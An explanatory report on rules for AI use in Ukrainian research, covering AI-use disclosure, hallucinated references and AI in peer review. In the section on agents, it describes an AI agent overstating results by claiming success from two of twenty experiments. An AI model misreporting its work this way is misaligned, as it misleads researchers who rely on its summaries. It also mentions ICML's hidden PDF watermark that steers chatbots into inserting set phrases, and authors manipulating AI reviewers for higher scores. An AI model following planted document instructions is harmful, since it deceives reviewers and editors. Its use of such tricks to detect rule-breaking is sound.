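Authors may also choose not to disclose AI use because they expect disclosure to count against them. *LLM or Human?* (2026), a study of research summaries, reviews 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which disclosing AI use consistently reduced trust in people and organisations. Trust fell because readers saw the work as less legitimate, and it fell less among readers who viewed AI favourably.

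An earlier experiment, recounted by Mirończuk, dealt with research directly. In 2023, Niszczota and Conway asked 402 people in the United States to judge a scientist who delegated part of a project to either a language model or a PhD student. When the scientist used the model, participants found the delegation less morally acceptable, trusted the scientist less to oversee future projects and expected less accurate work. But they were lay people, and nobody told them whether the scientist had checked the output. An editor reading Marchenko's statement would know about the simulated data and might react differently.

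*LLM or Human?* gives a more encouraging result for ordinary AI editing. The researchers varied how much AI had contributed to abstracts and whether readers knew about it. According to *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, readers rated abstracts written by people and edited by AI highest for clarity, and those written entirely by AI lowest for quality and trust. Without disclosure, readers speculated about where the text came from. Disclosure settled their suspicions and made the text seem more trustworthy.

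So the penalty seems to depend on what the author discloses and on what readers would otherwise assume. In many experiments, readers assume a person wrote the text if no AI use is disclosed. By 2026 many readers of scientific papers suspect AI anyway, so authors who stay silent can no longer count on that assumption. Silence is also risky because, as *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) points out, readers may credit a person with an AI text and then think worse of the text when they learn the truth.

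More detailed disclosure may reduce trust further. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod (2026) showed 40 people news stories with no AI disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one. The stories covered politics and lifestyle, with low or high AI involvement. Trust scores on a questionnaire and subscriptions fell only with the detailed disclosure. Participants checked sources more often after both kinds of disclosure, especially the detailed one.

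This result is a problem for GAIDeT, which is meant to replace one vague line of disclosure with specifics. But the extra checking is more useful in science than in news, and disclosure is meant to make referees look harder at AI-written code. The experiment was also small and studied news readers, who do not normally expect a methods section.

Suchikova says GAIDeT counters the stigma by giving tasks neutral names. "Language editing" sounds like an ordinary part of publishing, which matters to researchers writing in a second language. She also wants every paper to carry a GAIDeT statement beside its CRediT roles, so that declaring AI use no longer singles anyone out. Her approach could plausibly work, and journals could test it by giving referees the same manuscript with a GAIDeT statement, a vague statement or none. Meanwhile, editors could reduce the risk to authors by promising not to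 reject a paper merely for disclosing a permitted use.

### How much detail to require

Some critics of brief disclosure statements want authors to publish every prompt they typed into an AI tool. Suchikova calls this a dangerous path. A project may involve hundreds of prompts, and these can contain unpublished data or material under contract. Even the full record would not reproduce an output without the same model version, settings and connected tools. A GAIDeT declaration, by contrast, takes a few minutes to complete.

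The objection to publishing prompts is persuasive for a chemist who has spent months exchanging messages with a chatbot. It is weaker when one prompt led to an entire result, as OpenAI said of most of its mathematical proofs, and the mathematicians of AGMAI had good reason to ask AI companies for prompts. Prompts can also show who had an idea, even if rerunning them doesn't reproduce the answer. A sensible compromise is for researchers to keep their records private and show them if someone questions the paper. Mirończuk cites a related proposal by Hu, who prefers documented workflows to a detector's probability score as evidence of how a text was written.

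It is less clear whether researchers must disclose routine editing. GAIDeT lists proofreading as a task, so a strict reading would require a declaration from anyone who accepted a comma correction from an AI grammar checker. When parliament adopted the Law, its co-author Yulia Hryshyna, an MP, said that authors must indicate AI assistance "where appropriate", according to UNN's *Rules for AI use and education from age 14*. Article 8(4) contains no such qualification, but it applies only to generated objects, which probably include an AI translation of a whole paper but hardly a corrected comma.

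Mirończuk describes a scheme by Resnik and Hosseini with three levels of disclosure. Disclosure is mandatory when the use is intentional and substantial, such as when AI produces analysis that affects the conclusions or directly shapes the text. It is optional for editing, brainstorming or finding references, and unnecessary for incidental uses such as phrase suggestions. The boundaries are unclear, particularly for brainstorming, since an author should have to disclose a chatbot's suggestion if it becomes the paper's central hypothesis.

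Editors have not settled on a threshold either. In *Generative AI in Publishing* (Yan, Glickman and colleagues, 2026), a panel on statistical publishing agreed that authors should disclose consequential help from AI but differed on the requirements. The day after the ministry published its recommendations, Коваленко reported that Springer Nature's head of journal policy wanted journals to ask how authors used AI, what risks that created and whether people kept proper control, instead of relying on lists of permitted and forbidden tools.

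For Ukrainian institutions, the most workable threshold for disclosure is how the AI's help affects the work. An internal act could exempt spelling and formatting but require a statement for translation, code, images and anything else that changes the content or evidence. It should also cover ideas and choices of method. The act cannot exempt an object that the Law already covers, because Article 12 does not allow internal acts to contradict the Law.

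The Leiden Madtrics post *GAIDeT*, which introduces the taxonomy, ends with a one-sentence disclosure that ChatGPT-4 was used for translation, proofreading and editing. That is enough for a blog post in which AI only worked on the language, but a referee would need far more detail for a clinical study.

### Disclosure without understanding

Other critics reject the idea that disclosure makes AI use responsible. Leiden Madtrics' *Why AI transparency is not enough* argues that a researcher who delegates a task to AI has made a methodological decision and should explain why they trust a closed model. On this view, a tick-box form omits this explanation and makes every use look legitimate. The critics also point to broader harms, including the use of other people's work as training data, environmental damage and the loss of research skills. They ask what editors are supposed to do with the disclosed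 information.

A defender of GAIDeT replied in a comment on the post that the taxonomy is for recording tasks delegated to AI, not for judging whether researchers should use it. This fairly answers the complaint about environmental harm, which no disclosure form could resolve, but it does not fully answer the point about method. A biologist normally has to justify an unusual statistical test, so it is reasonable to expect the same justification when a model chooses the test.

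Mirończuk also distinguishes routine delegation, such as formatting, from cognitive delegation, in which the researcher relies on AI output to decide what the paper should claim or how to support it. Cognitive delegation can be acceptable if the researcher can still understand, justify and defend the resulting claims without appealing to the model, but a disclosure statement cannot prove that the researcher can do so.

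The same GAIDeT task can fall on either side of this line. One researcher might ask a model for possible references, read each one and run a separate database search, while another might accept the model's selection as the state of the field. Both would tick "literature search", and both declarations would include "full human oversight".

The GAIDeT paper acknowledges that its taxonomy cannot guarantee verification, and describes it as a tool for honest researchers, not a way of catching dishonest ones. Journals could make the disclosure more informative by adding a required field for how the author checked each task. For a literature search, the author could state that they opened every cited paper and confirmed that it supports the claim. An author could lie about that too, but a referee could test the answer by looking up a few of the references.

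## Fabricated data, text and references

The ministry forbids researchers to use AI to fabricate information. Its announcement doesn't define fabrication or give an example, but Article 8(2) of the Law on Academic Integrity requires an academic work to contain reliable information and nothing its author has fabricated or falsified. Authors must also identify any assumptions or unproven claims.

Article 27 defines fabrication as inventing data or facts about the results of one's own academic activity. Article 28 defines falsification as deliberately changing existing data in a way that produces knowingly false information about results. For example, making up a melting point is fabrication, while measuring it and then altering the figure is falsification.

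The ministry's ban mentions only fabrication. Using an AI image editor to remove unwanted cells from a microscope photograph may therefore fall outside the ban as announced, but Article 28 clearly covers it.

### Data invented on purpose

Both the ban and Article 27 clearly apply to a researcher who asks a chatbot for 200 plausible patient records and reports them as a clinical trial. The editors on the panel described by Yan and colleagues could not agree on how much AI help authors should disclose, but they did not disagree about fabricated data, and three of them said that no author may fabricate it.

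According to *Scientific slop*, an article about genomics, AI has made deliberate fabrication cheaper and harder to detect. This benefits paper mills, which sell fraudulent or low-quality manuscripts to researchers who need publications.

An audit in *The Lancet* by Maxim Topaz and colleagues at Columbia University found a likely example. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), two people were the core co-authors of 11 papers in a single surgical journal in 2025, which contained 15 invented references on subjects as varied as gene-editing diagnostics, AI-guided nanovaccines and gut bacteria. Few surgical teams work on all of these. The pattern fits a paper mill but doesn't prove that anyone sold the papers or that a language model wrote them.

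The Law has a gap concerning the customers of such businesses. Article 23 covers an author who hands over a work for someone else to sign, but it is written for works created by a person. If software wrote the whole work, Article 29, on undeclared AI output, fits better.

### Why language models invent references

A hallucinated reference is an AI-generated citation to a work that does not exist or does not say what is claimed. A language model writes a reference like any other text, by predicting which words are likely to come next. As *Comparison of reference management software with new artificial intelligence-based tools* explains, the model does not know whether the result is accurate. It can combine a typical title, a researcher who works in the field and a journal that publishes on the subject, all plausible, into a reference to a paper that does not exist.

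The names in these references are consistent with that explanation. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) matched some of the names to real researchers, who had 68.8% more publications than the researchers in comparable genuine citations. Prolific authors appear more often in training text, so models are probably more likely to produce their names.

Models that search the web do better, because they can copy the details from a real record. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026) examined 641 references that AI systems from mid-2025 had suggested and a human expert had not found. ChatGPT Deep Research, which searches before it answers, invented none of its references and got every detail right in 78% of them. The other systems invented a few, and mismatched details were common overall.

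The ethicists Hosseini and Resnik expect fabricated citations to persist because hallucination is "inextricably linked to how LLMs operate" (quoted in Retraction Watch, *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, 2026). This seems right for a model that answers without searching. The Deep Research result suggests that search can remove most invented titles, though a model can still find a real paper and misreport it.

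### How many reach published papers

The best-known cases come from NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences. GPTZero, which sells detection software, ran the papers accepted in 2025 through a tool that looks up each citation on the web and in academic databases. Its staff then checked the flagged citations by hand. Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, in *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, reported at least 100 hallucinated citations among 4,841 papers. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reanalysed these citations and counted 53 affected papers, about 1% of those accepted. Three to five referees had reviewed each affected paper.

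A later audit, *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026), gave a higher figure. It found at least two likely hallucinated references in roughly one in twenty 2025 papers from NeurIPS and from USENIX Security, a computer security conference. It ignored small errors such as a wrong year but counted references to real papers with a substantially wrong list of authors, which may explain part of the difference from GPTZero's count. It also found likely hallucinations in award-winning papers.

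Fabricated references had quickly become more common in natural language processing. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found nearly 300 papers containing them at three conference series in 2024 and 2025. Half of these papers were from the most recent conference.

In medicine, Topaz and colleagues examined 2.5 million papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. Their software checked 97.1 million references against the records their identifiers pointed to, then searched four databases for any that did not match. CIDRAP reported that the software found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one rose from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. The software's precision was 91%, so roughly one in eleven flagged references may have been genuine.

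Zhao and colleagues used a different method on 111 million references from three preprint servers and PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical papers. They looked up every title in two large databases, then searched Google Scholar for those they didn't find. Some real works never turn up in such searches, so the researchers did not label individual references as hallucinated. They took the share of unmatched references before ChatGPT as the normal error rate and counted only the excess.

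By August 2025 that excess had reached 0.27% of references in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, a server for social science and law. Projecting the trend to the end of the year gave an estimated 146,932 hallucinated citations for 2025 across the four collections.

The two large audits produced very different results. For PubMed Central, Zhao and colleagues estimated 8,140 hallucinated citations in August 2025 alone, twice what the *Lancet* team found in more than three years. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), which compares the audits, notes that the *Lancet* team could verify only references with a DOI or a PubMed number. An invented reference may have neither, which partly explains the difference. The true number is probably nearer the higher estimate, if ordinary matching errors did not also increase after 2022.

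An editor who treated an automatic flag as proof of fabrication would accuse many innocent authors. In *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), software checked 5,514 citations in surveys of AI research and failed to verify 939. The program had misread the text in 78.5% of these cases, and only 5.1% had no close match in the databases. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education research, began with 464 suspect references and confirmed 30 after checking by hand.

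Referees and editors catch few hallucinated references. Zhao and colleagues took 2,241 biology preprints that contained unmatched references, checked their published versions, and estimated that 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still there.

Most papers with fabricated references contain only a few. In the *Lancet* audit, 91% of affected papers had one or two, and Zhao and colleagues also found the fabricated references spread thinly across many papers. Someone inventing evidence on purpose would have little reason to add one false reference to fifty real ones. In most cases, the author more likely accepted a chatbot's suggestions without looking them up.

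### Whether carelessness counts as fabrication

The ministry's ban on using AI to fabricate information probably does not cover an author who tells readers something false without meaning to, because "using" AI to fabricate suggests a purpose. The author is still responsible under the ministry's principle that a person always answers for fact-checking.

The author has also broken two duties in the Law. Article 8(2) requires a work to contain only reliable information, and a reference to a non-existent source is not reliable. Article 6 requires researchers to assess the reliability of the earlier results they build on, and they cannot do this for a paper nobody has read.

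It is harder to say whether the author has committed fabrication. Article 28 requires a deliberate change, but Article 27 does not include the word "deliberate", so a strict university could argue that fabrication needs no intent. However, "inventing" implies that the person knew the information was made up, and an author who pasted in a chatbot's reference invented nothing. Article 20 also requires the university to establish guilt, but it does not say whether carelessness is enough, and the Law's list of definitions does not include guilt.

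The definition in Article 27 also fits references poorly because it concerns the author's own results, and a non-existent paper attributed to someone else is not one of them. Read literally, the definition may not cover an author who invents a source on purpose, although doing so is plainly dishonest and breaches Article 8(2).

A similar argument is under way in the United States. *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* proposes treating these citations as fabricated data when a paper uses citations as data, most clearly in a systematic review, which draws its conclusions from a set of published studies. The paper concedes that the officials who wrote the federal definition it relies on, more than two decades ago, were probably not thinking of AI, but argues that the reasons behind the definition apply equally well to AI.

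The distinction would work in Ukraine too. The set of studies in a systematic review is the reviewer's own result, so an invented entry could come under Article 27, at least if the reviewer knew about it. A stray false reference in an introduction would not fall under that article. The problem is also worse in reviews, where the *Lancet* audit found 16.7 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, against 10.6 for other types.

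Article 29 may also apply to some careless authors, because it does not require intent. Someone who copies a chatbot's reference list into a paper without disclosing it could breach the article whether or not they knew that an entry was false. A disclosure statement would avoid that breach but would not correct the false reference.

A careless author has usually neglected a duty to check rather than fabricated anything, but this distinction becomes less convincing as the errors multiply. CIDRAP describes a 2025 paper on urinary surgery in which 60% of the 30 references that were checked did not exist. The fake references all fitted the paper's narrow topic and named real urologists. Looking up three or four of them would probably have exposed the problem, so it is hard to believe that the authors checked at all. Universities should decide in advance how they will treat such cases, since the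 Law leaves room to read them as either a failure to check or fabrication. Journals have an easier decision because they can reject a paper whatever the author intended. One editor on the panel described by Yan and colleagues did so after finding a fabricated reference.

Hallucinated results raise the same question about intent, and they are more dangerous than invented references. Readers can look up a reference, but if a chatbot summarises a table of measurements and adds an average that nobody calculated, they may have no way to check that average. *Scientific slop* similarly compares an invented court case, which lawyers can look for in an indexed collection, with an invented link between a gene variant and a trait.

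### Declared synthetic data

Synthetic data are data that a program generates, often to resemble real measurements. Researchers use them to test a method on a problem with a known answer, as the imaginary ecologist Olena Marchenko did with her script, or to share in place of confidential medical records. Both uses are legitimate, and the ban should not apply to them. Researchers who report that a model generated 1,000 patient records are describing their work truthfully.

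The ministry's announcement does not mention synthetic data, and Article 27 does not say that invented data must be presented as real to count as fabrication. A cautious ethics committee could misread either text as prohibiting synthetic data even when it is declared. The rest of the Law supports allowing declared synthetic data. Article 8(4) allows generated objects if the author declares them, and Article 29 applies only to undeclared ones. Article 5 also lets teachers show students fabricated data for teaching purposes, such as developing critical thinking. One sentence in an internal act could clarify the rule.

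AI-generated data can be poor evidence even when researchers declare them. If a sociologist has a language model answer a questionnaire in place of 500 voters and says so, the sociologist deceives nobody, but the answers are evidence about the model rather than about voters. Using them to conclude how Ukrainians will vote would still breach the duty in Article 6 to base conclusions on proper evidence.

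The "synthetic" label can also get lost. *Scientific slop* warns of a gradual loss of provenance, in which nobody can trace where a claim came from. If a dataset is labelled as synthetic only in a methods section, the file may later circulate without that section, and another team may take the data for real measurements. Authors should put the label in the file itself.

### When an agent overstates its results

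AI agents can now run experiments and write them up, which adds a risk that checking references will not detect. An agent might try a new training method in twenty experiments, see an improvement in two of them and write that the method works. One editor on the panel described by Yan and colleagues had seen a related problem in a submission whose authors disclosed that AI had generated the design and the simulation. Both looked finished but lacked depth.

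An overstated conclusion can rest on real experiments and correctly copied numbers, so it may not involve fabrication under Article 27. But a researcher who publishes it has still failed to draw conclusions from proper evidence. To notice the problem, the researcher has to compare the agent's summary with the logs and raw results, which is tempting to skip when the report is well written.

### What a researcher has to check

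Checking whether a cited work exists is the easy part of checking references, and software can do most of it. Russinovich and colleagues put the cost at about four cents per paper in one large scan. At that rate, checking all 5,290 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 would have cost a little over $200. A person still has to examine whatever the software flags.

The harder part is checking whether the source supports the claim. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026) uses the term "content corruption" for citing a real paper with correct details when it does not say what the author reports. Zhao and colleagues consider this more common than invented titles, and reliable tools for detecting it are still in development. The author has to open each source and find the relevant passage.

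Other kinds of output need different checks. A researcher should be able to trace every number to a data file or a program run, compare every image with the original, and test code on a case with a known answer. Asking another AI to check the work is useful but has limits. One editor on the panel described by Yan and colleagues doubted that an AI checking a mathematical proof would avoid repeating the mistake of the AI that wrote it.

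Checking sources this way may take more time than the chatbot saved by drafting the literature review. Opening 50 sources and spending ten minutes on each takes more than eight hours. Less experienced researchers are most at risk because they are less likely to recognise a false title at a glance. Zhao and colleagues found that authors who cited non-existent works generally had fewer earlier publications than their peers.

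The eight hours are not extra work, because researchers were always supposed to read what they cite. A chatbot can save them the searching and typing but not the reading, so anyone who saves more time than that has probably skipped a step. Many authors did so before AI. Reviews cited by the *Lancet* team found errors in about a quarter of references in medical journals.

The objection is stronger when checking a result is as hard as producing it, as with an unfamiliar proof or a long statistical analysis. Researchers can make checking easier, for example by asking for the exact passage behind each citation and the script behind each number. If checking still takes longer than working by hand, there is little reason to delegate the task.

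## Peer review of manuscripts by AI

Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation (Мінцифра) instructs reviewers to keep manuscripts confidential and forbids them to delegate the expert assessment to a neural network. A referee who uploads a manuscript to ChatGPT and asks for a report breaks both rules. The rules have different grounds, however, and a referee can break one without breaking the other.

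### Confidentiality and judgement

Confidentiality protects authors, whose unpublished manuscripts may contain data or a patentable idea that a competitor could use. A referee who pastes a manuscript into a commercial chatbot gives a copy to the company that runs it, which may store the text or train later models on it. NeurIPS therefore forbids reviewers from disclosing submissions to anyone, "including any unsanctioned LLMs".

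Whether this ground applies depends on how the referee runs the model. A model on the referee's own computer sends nothing to an outside company, so it may avoid the problem. ICML, another of the largest machine-learning conferences, lets some of its reviewers use self-hosted models and commercial services that do not train on users' data and limit how long they keep it. The organisers admit this is an oversimplification. For example, a "local" model on a shared university server may keep logs that other staff can read.

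The ban on delegating the assessment concerns who evaluates the work, so it applies however the referee runs the model. Even when a manuscript is already a public preprint and little about it remains secret, the referee may not ask a model whether it deserves publication. A referee who uploads an unpublished manuscript to a public chatbot just to have a difficult paragraph explained has leaked it, but has not delegated any judgement.

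### How common AI-written reviews are

The clearest figures come from ICLR, a machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews. In *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, Emi (2025) ran the reviews for the 2026 conference through a detector that sorts texts into five categories, from fully human-written to fully AI-generated. It classified 15,899 reviews (21%) as fully AI-generated and over half of all reviews as having some AI involvement.

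Emi's company, Pangram, sells the detector. As a control, Emi ran it on reviews from ICLR 2022, written before ChatGPT existed. It marked none of them as fully AI-generated and about one in 1,000 as lightly edited by AI. Few of the 15,899 reviews are therefore likely to have been written without AI. The control cannot measure how often the detector confuses a referee's own report, polished by a chatbot, with one the chatbot wrote.

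The 21% is also not a count of proven violations. ICLR allowed reviewers to use AI if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the output, although having AI write a whole review could breach the conference's code of ethics.

Reviews with more AI involvement also gave higher scores. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports average scores of about 4.1 for fully human reviews and 4.4 for fully AI-generated ones. Emi argues that reviewers must be outsourcing their judgement, since scores would be the same if they used AI only for wording. That is plausible, but reviewers who rely on AI may already be more lenient.

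A Ukrainian history journal probably receives fewer AI-written reviews than machine-learning venues do, because machine-learning researchers know generative AI tools unusually well. But the practice has spread beyond computing. According to the headline of a 2026 *Nature* report, more than half of researchers now use AI for peer review, often against guidance.

### AI feedback on reviewers' drafts

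ICLR had earlier tested a use of AI that left people to assess the papers. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul et al., 2025) describes a randomised trial at the 2025 conference, in which a system built on Claude Sonnet 3.5 commented on reviews people had already submitted. It looked for vague criticism, questions the paper already answered and unprofessional remarks. The researchers designed it not to add new criticisms of the paper. Only the reviewer and the conference's chairs could see the comments, and the reviewer could ignore them.

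The researchers randomly assigned papers to have none, half or all of their reviews selected for feedback. Of 44,831 reviews, 18,946 received it. Reviewers then revised 26.6% of these, compared with 9.4% of reviews in the control group. One reviewer had asked how a method performed on the Llama model. The system pointed to a table with those results, and the reviewer asked about a newer version of Llama instead.

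Two AI researchers compared 100 pairs of original and revised reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. The sample came from reviewers who had adopted most of the suggestions, so it shows the feedback at its best. Among all reviewers selected for feedback, reviews grew by only 14 words more than in the control group. The acceptance rate was 32.3% for papers with at least one selected review and 30.8% for the others, a difference that was not statistically significant.

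Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Review*, surveyed and interviewed reviewers from the trial and found opportunities and tensions in the tool.

This use seems compatible with the ministry's ban because a person assesses the paper and the AI comments on that person's report. However, the AI had to read the manuscript, so a journal that copied the design would need a way to run it confidentially.

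### A labelled AI review for every paper

AAAI, a general AI conference, went further. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that all 22,977 main-track papers that reached full review at AAAI-26 received one clearly labelled AI review. These reviews contained no scores or recommendations and replaced no human reviewers. The system examined each paper in five stages, with tools for running code and searching the web, and then criticised and revised its own draft. It produced all the reviews in less than a day, for under $1 per paper.

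The organisers collected 5,834 survey responses from authors, reviewers and senior committee members. Respondents rated AI reviews above human ones on six of nine criteria, with the largest advantage, 0.67 points on a five-point scale, in identifying technical errors. They also thought the AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors. The most frequent complaint in written comments was poor judgement of a paper's novelty and importance.

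Among reviewers and senior committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI had found problems a person would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it had changed their view of the paper.

These opinions come from people who chose to respond and knew which reviews came from AI. The organisers therefore also planted errors in published papers, making 783 altered versions, and used another model to check whether each AI review found the error. The full system caught 64% of the errors, while the same kind of model given a single prompt caught 43%.

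### ICML's two policies

In 2026, ICML let authors and reviewers state which of two policies on language models in peer review they wanted. Under the conservative policy, reviewers could not use the models. Under the permissive one, reviewers could use them to understand the paper and related work and to polish their reviews, but not to identify strengths and weaknesses, suggest questions for the authors or draft the review. For 29.4% of main-track papers, authors insisted on the conservative policy.

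Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, used the arrangement for a randomised trial. Of 16,877 papers whose authors accepted either policy, the researchers moved 1,686 to the conservative one and left the rest under the permissive one. The results were almost identical:

| Outcome | Conservative policy | Permissive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
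| Mean score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Mean reviewer confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Mean review length (characters) | 3,383 | 3,633 |

Area chairs, the senior researchers who oversaw the reviews, rated reviews under the permissive policy 0.08 points higher on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. Their preference for longer reviews may partly explain this. Some papers under the permissive policy also had reviewers who could not use AI, which weakened the contrast between the policies. But Kim, Deng and colleagues separately randomised 1,920 reviewers and compared the two groups' reviews of the same 940 papers. They again found almost no difference in scores, and this time no difference in rated quality.

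Both policies prohibited referees from delegating the assessment to AI, so the trial cannot show what would happen if ICML allowed it. It does suggest that letting referees use AI for comprehension and wording makes little difference to which papers are accepted, and that a journal that bans even these uses loses little in review quality.

Many reviewers broke the rules under both policies. In an anonymous survey after the conference, 22.5% of respondents under the conservative policy said they had used a language model. Under the permissive policy, 36.5% reported at least one prohibited use, such as brainstorming criticisms or drafting part of the review. They often blamed their workload or said they were unsure what was allowed. Particularly engaged reviewers were more likely to answer the survey, but reweighting the answers to correct for this barely changed the figures.

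ICML's organisers caught far fewer reviews that used AI. They had placed a hidden watermark in each paper's PDF that caused most chatbots to include two preselected phrases in a review, and they checked every match by hand. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reported that they found 795 such reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use AI. The organisers deleted these reviews and rejected 497 papers linked to 398 of the reviewers, who were reviewing as a condition of submitting their own work.

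The organisers calculated a one in 10,000 chance that they had wrongly flagged even one review. The watermark mainly caught people who uploaded the PDF and copied the answer, and anyone who knew about it could get around it. It flagged only about 1.5% of the reviews under the conservative policy.

The prohibition still changed reviewers' behaviour. Among the randomised reviewers, Pangram's detector classified 48.2% of reviews as human-written under the conservative policy and 35.4% under the permissive one. Of the surveyed reviewers who explained why they had not used AI, 61.7% mentioned the rules. If Ukrainian journals adopt the ministry's ban, they can expect a similar result, with many referees complying and a substantial minority ignoring it.

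### How AI criticisms compare with human ones

Surveys and acceptance rates are weak evidence of whether a particular criticism is right. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' referees and from three AI models. The scientists judged whether each one was correct, important and supported by enough evidence.

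GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a combined measure of all three, against 48.2% for the highest-rated human referee on each paper. The other two models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, did about as well as that referee. The models made more incorrect criticisms than that referee, but their correct ones were more often important and well supported. About a quarter of the AI criticisms were about issues that no human referee had mentioned.

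The comparison probably favours the models somewhat. The researchers limited them to five criticisms per paper, while the human referees averaged nearly nine and had no reason to leave out small remarks. Every paper had also been good enough to publish after revision, so the study did not test whether AI would recognise a paper that should not be published. Even so, the study makes it hard to defend the ban by claiming that AI reviews are always superficial.

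The models' criticisms were much more alike than the referees', with pairs of AI reviewers overlapping on 21% of their points and pairs of human reviewers on 3%. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) reports the same tendency in AI reviews generated for the study from 60 ICLR papers. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while the most common phrases in human reviews appeared for fewer than 1%. The difference was smaller in the reviews that ICLR actually received, perhaps because people had used different models and prompts.

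Baumann and colleagues also found that human scores predicted ICLR's acceptance decisions better than AI scores did. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the people who made the decisions could see the human scores. Human decisions are also unreliable. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers in 2014 and 2021, each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

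### Whether the ban is justified

The first argument for using AI in peer review is the shortage of referees. Submissions to ICML rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026, and AAAI needed a committee of more than 28,000 people, nearly three times the previous year's. Reviewers under such pressure miss things. Kim, Deng and colleagues cite an experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a deliberately inserted flaw, while GPT-4 could find certain flaws of this kind.

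AI could also shorten the wait for a decision, but only if it replaces a step that people now perform. Although AAAI's system wrote its reviews in a day, authors still had to wait for the human reviewers. Of the ICML reviewers who used AI, 76.3% said it saved them time, but a journal benefits only if reviewers return their reports sooner or accept more invitations.

The favourable results come mostly from carefully built systems that an organiser or research team ran openly, and achieving them does not require a referee to delegate the assessment in private. A tired referee with a chatbot is more likely to type one prompt, the method that missed more than half of the planted errors at AAAI. An editor who wanted an AI review could get a better one for about a dollar. An editor asks a referee for an independent opinion from someone who knows the field, and a referee who secretly forwards a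 model's report has not given one.

If several referees have similar AI programs write their reports, the editor may mistake the similarity of those reports for agreement among specialists. Baumann and colleagues add that authors can manipulate AI reviewers into giving higher scores without improving the science.

As with authorship, accountability is the more lasting reason for the ban. An editor can ask a referee to explain a criticism and stop inviting one who invents problems. A referee who has checked every point in an AI report can answer for it, but Emi cites the economist Alex Imas's argument that judging whether an AI review is good takes as much effort as reviewing the paper. Among ICML reviewers who used AI, 82.6% said they stood behind every substantive claim in their reviews. Others were less comfortable, and one admitted being "influenced by the LLM to change the final judgment".

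The ministry is therefore right to stop referees from delegating their assessment to AI, even if a model would sometimes write the better report. The argument is weaker for a small journal in a narrow field that cannot find a second referee. Its authors may otherwise wait another six months, and a labelled AI report that the editor checks could be better than that delay.

### What a Ukrainian reviewer may still do

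The ministry's announcement does not define "expert assessment" or list permitted uses for reviewers. The safe scenario of editing and translating a finished text should cover a referee's own report. The table shows how the two grounds apply to this and other common uses.

| Use of AI | Does it delegate the assessment? | Could it reveal the manuscript? |
|---|---|---|
| Polishing or translating the referee's finished report | No | Yes, if the report describes unpublished results |
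| Asking about a general concept or statistical method | No | Not if the question omits details of the paper |
| Searching for related published work | Probably not, if the referee judges the novelty | Yes, if the query describes the new idea |
| Explaining or summarising the manuscript | Unclear | Yes, unless the model runs privately |
| Checking a proof, calculation or code | Unclear | Yes, unless the model runs privately |
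| Identifying strengths and weaknesses or recommending a decision | Yes | Yes, unless the model runs privately |

Polishing a report's wording is the safest use, but it still needs care. A referee who asks a chatbot to correct the grammar of a sentence such as "the claimed 40% rise in yield depends on one outlier" discloses an unpublished result. The referee can remove such details first or use a local model. It is also sensible to compare the edited text with the original, because a program that makes a report more polite may turn a serious objection into a suggestion.

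The ministry does not say in its announcement whether a referee may show the manuscript to a local model, or whether consent from the authors or the journal would make an outside service acceptable. Until a journal covers both cases in its policy, a referee should ask the editor before giving the manuscript to any model.

Technical checks are harder to classify. If a model flags a suspicious equation and the referee works through it to confirm the mistake, the referee has arguably made the assessment. A referee who copies the model's objection into the report without checking it has delegated the assessment. ICML did not explicitly address this use, and 40.7% of the surveyed reviewers under its permissive policy had checked technical correctness with AI. A Ukrainian journal would do better to address such checks explicitly.

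ICML's permissive policy allowed reviewers to ask a model clarifying questions about a paper but not to ask it for a summary. Its sample workflow is easier to follow than this fine distinction. The reviewer reads the paper with the model's help, writes down the strengths, weaknesses and overall judgement without it, and then uses it only to polish the text. A journal that trusts a particular tool with its manuscripts could adopt this workflow almost unchanged.

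It is also unclear whether referees must disclose their use of AI. The ministry asks for GAIDeT statements from researchers, and Article 8(4) of the Law applies to academic works, which might not include a confidential referee's report. Kim, Deng and colleagues suggest a form on which referees could record, for example, that they used a model to help verify a theorem. An editor could then check that part of the report more closely.

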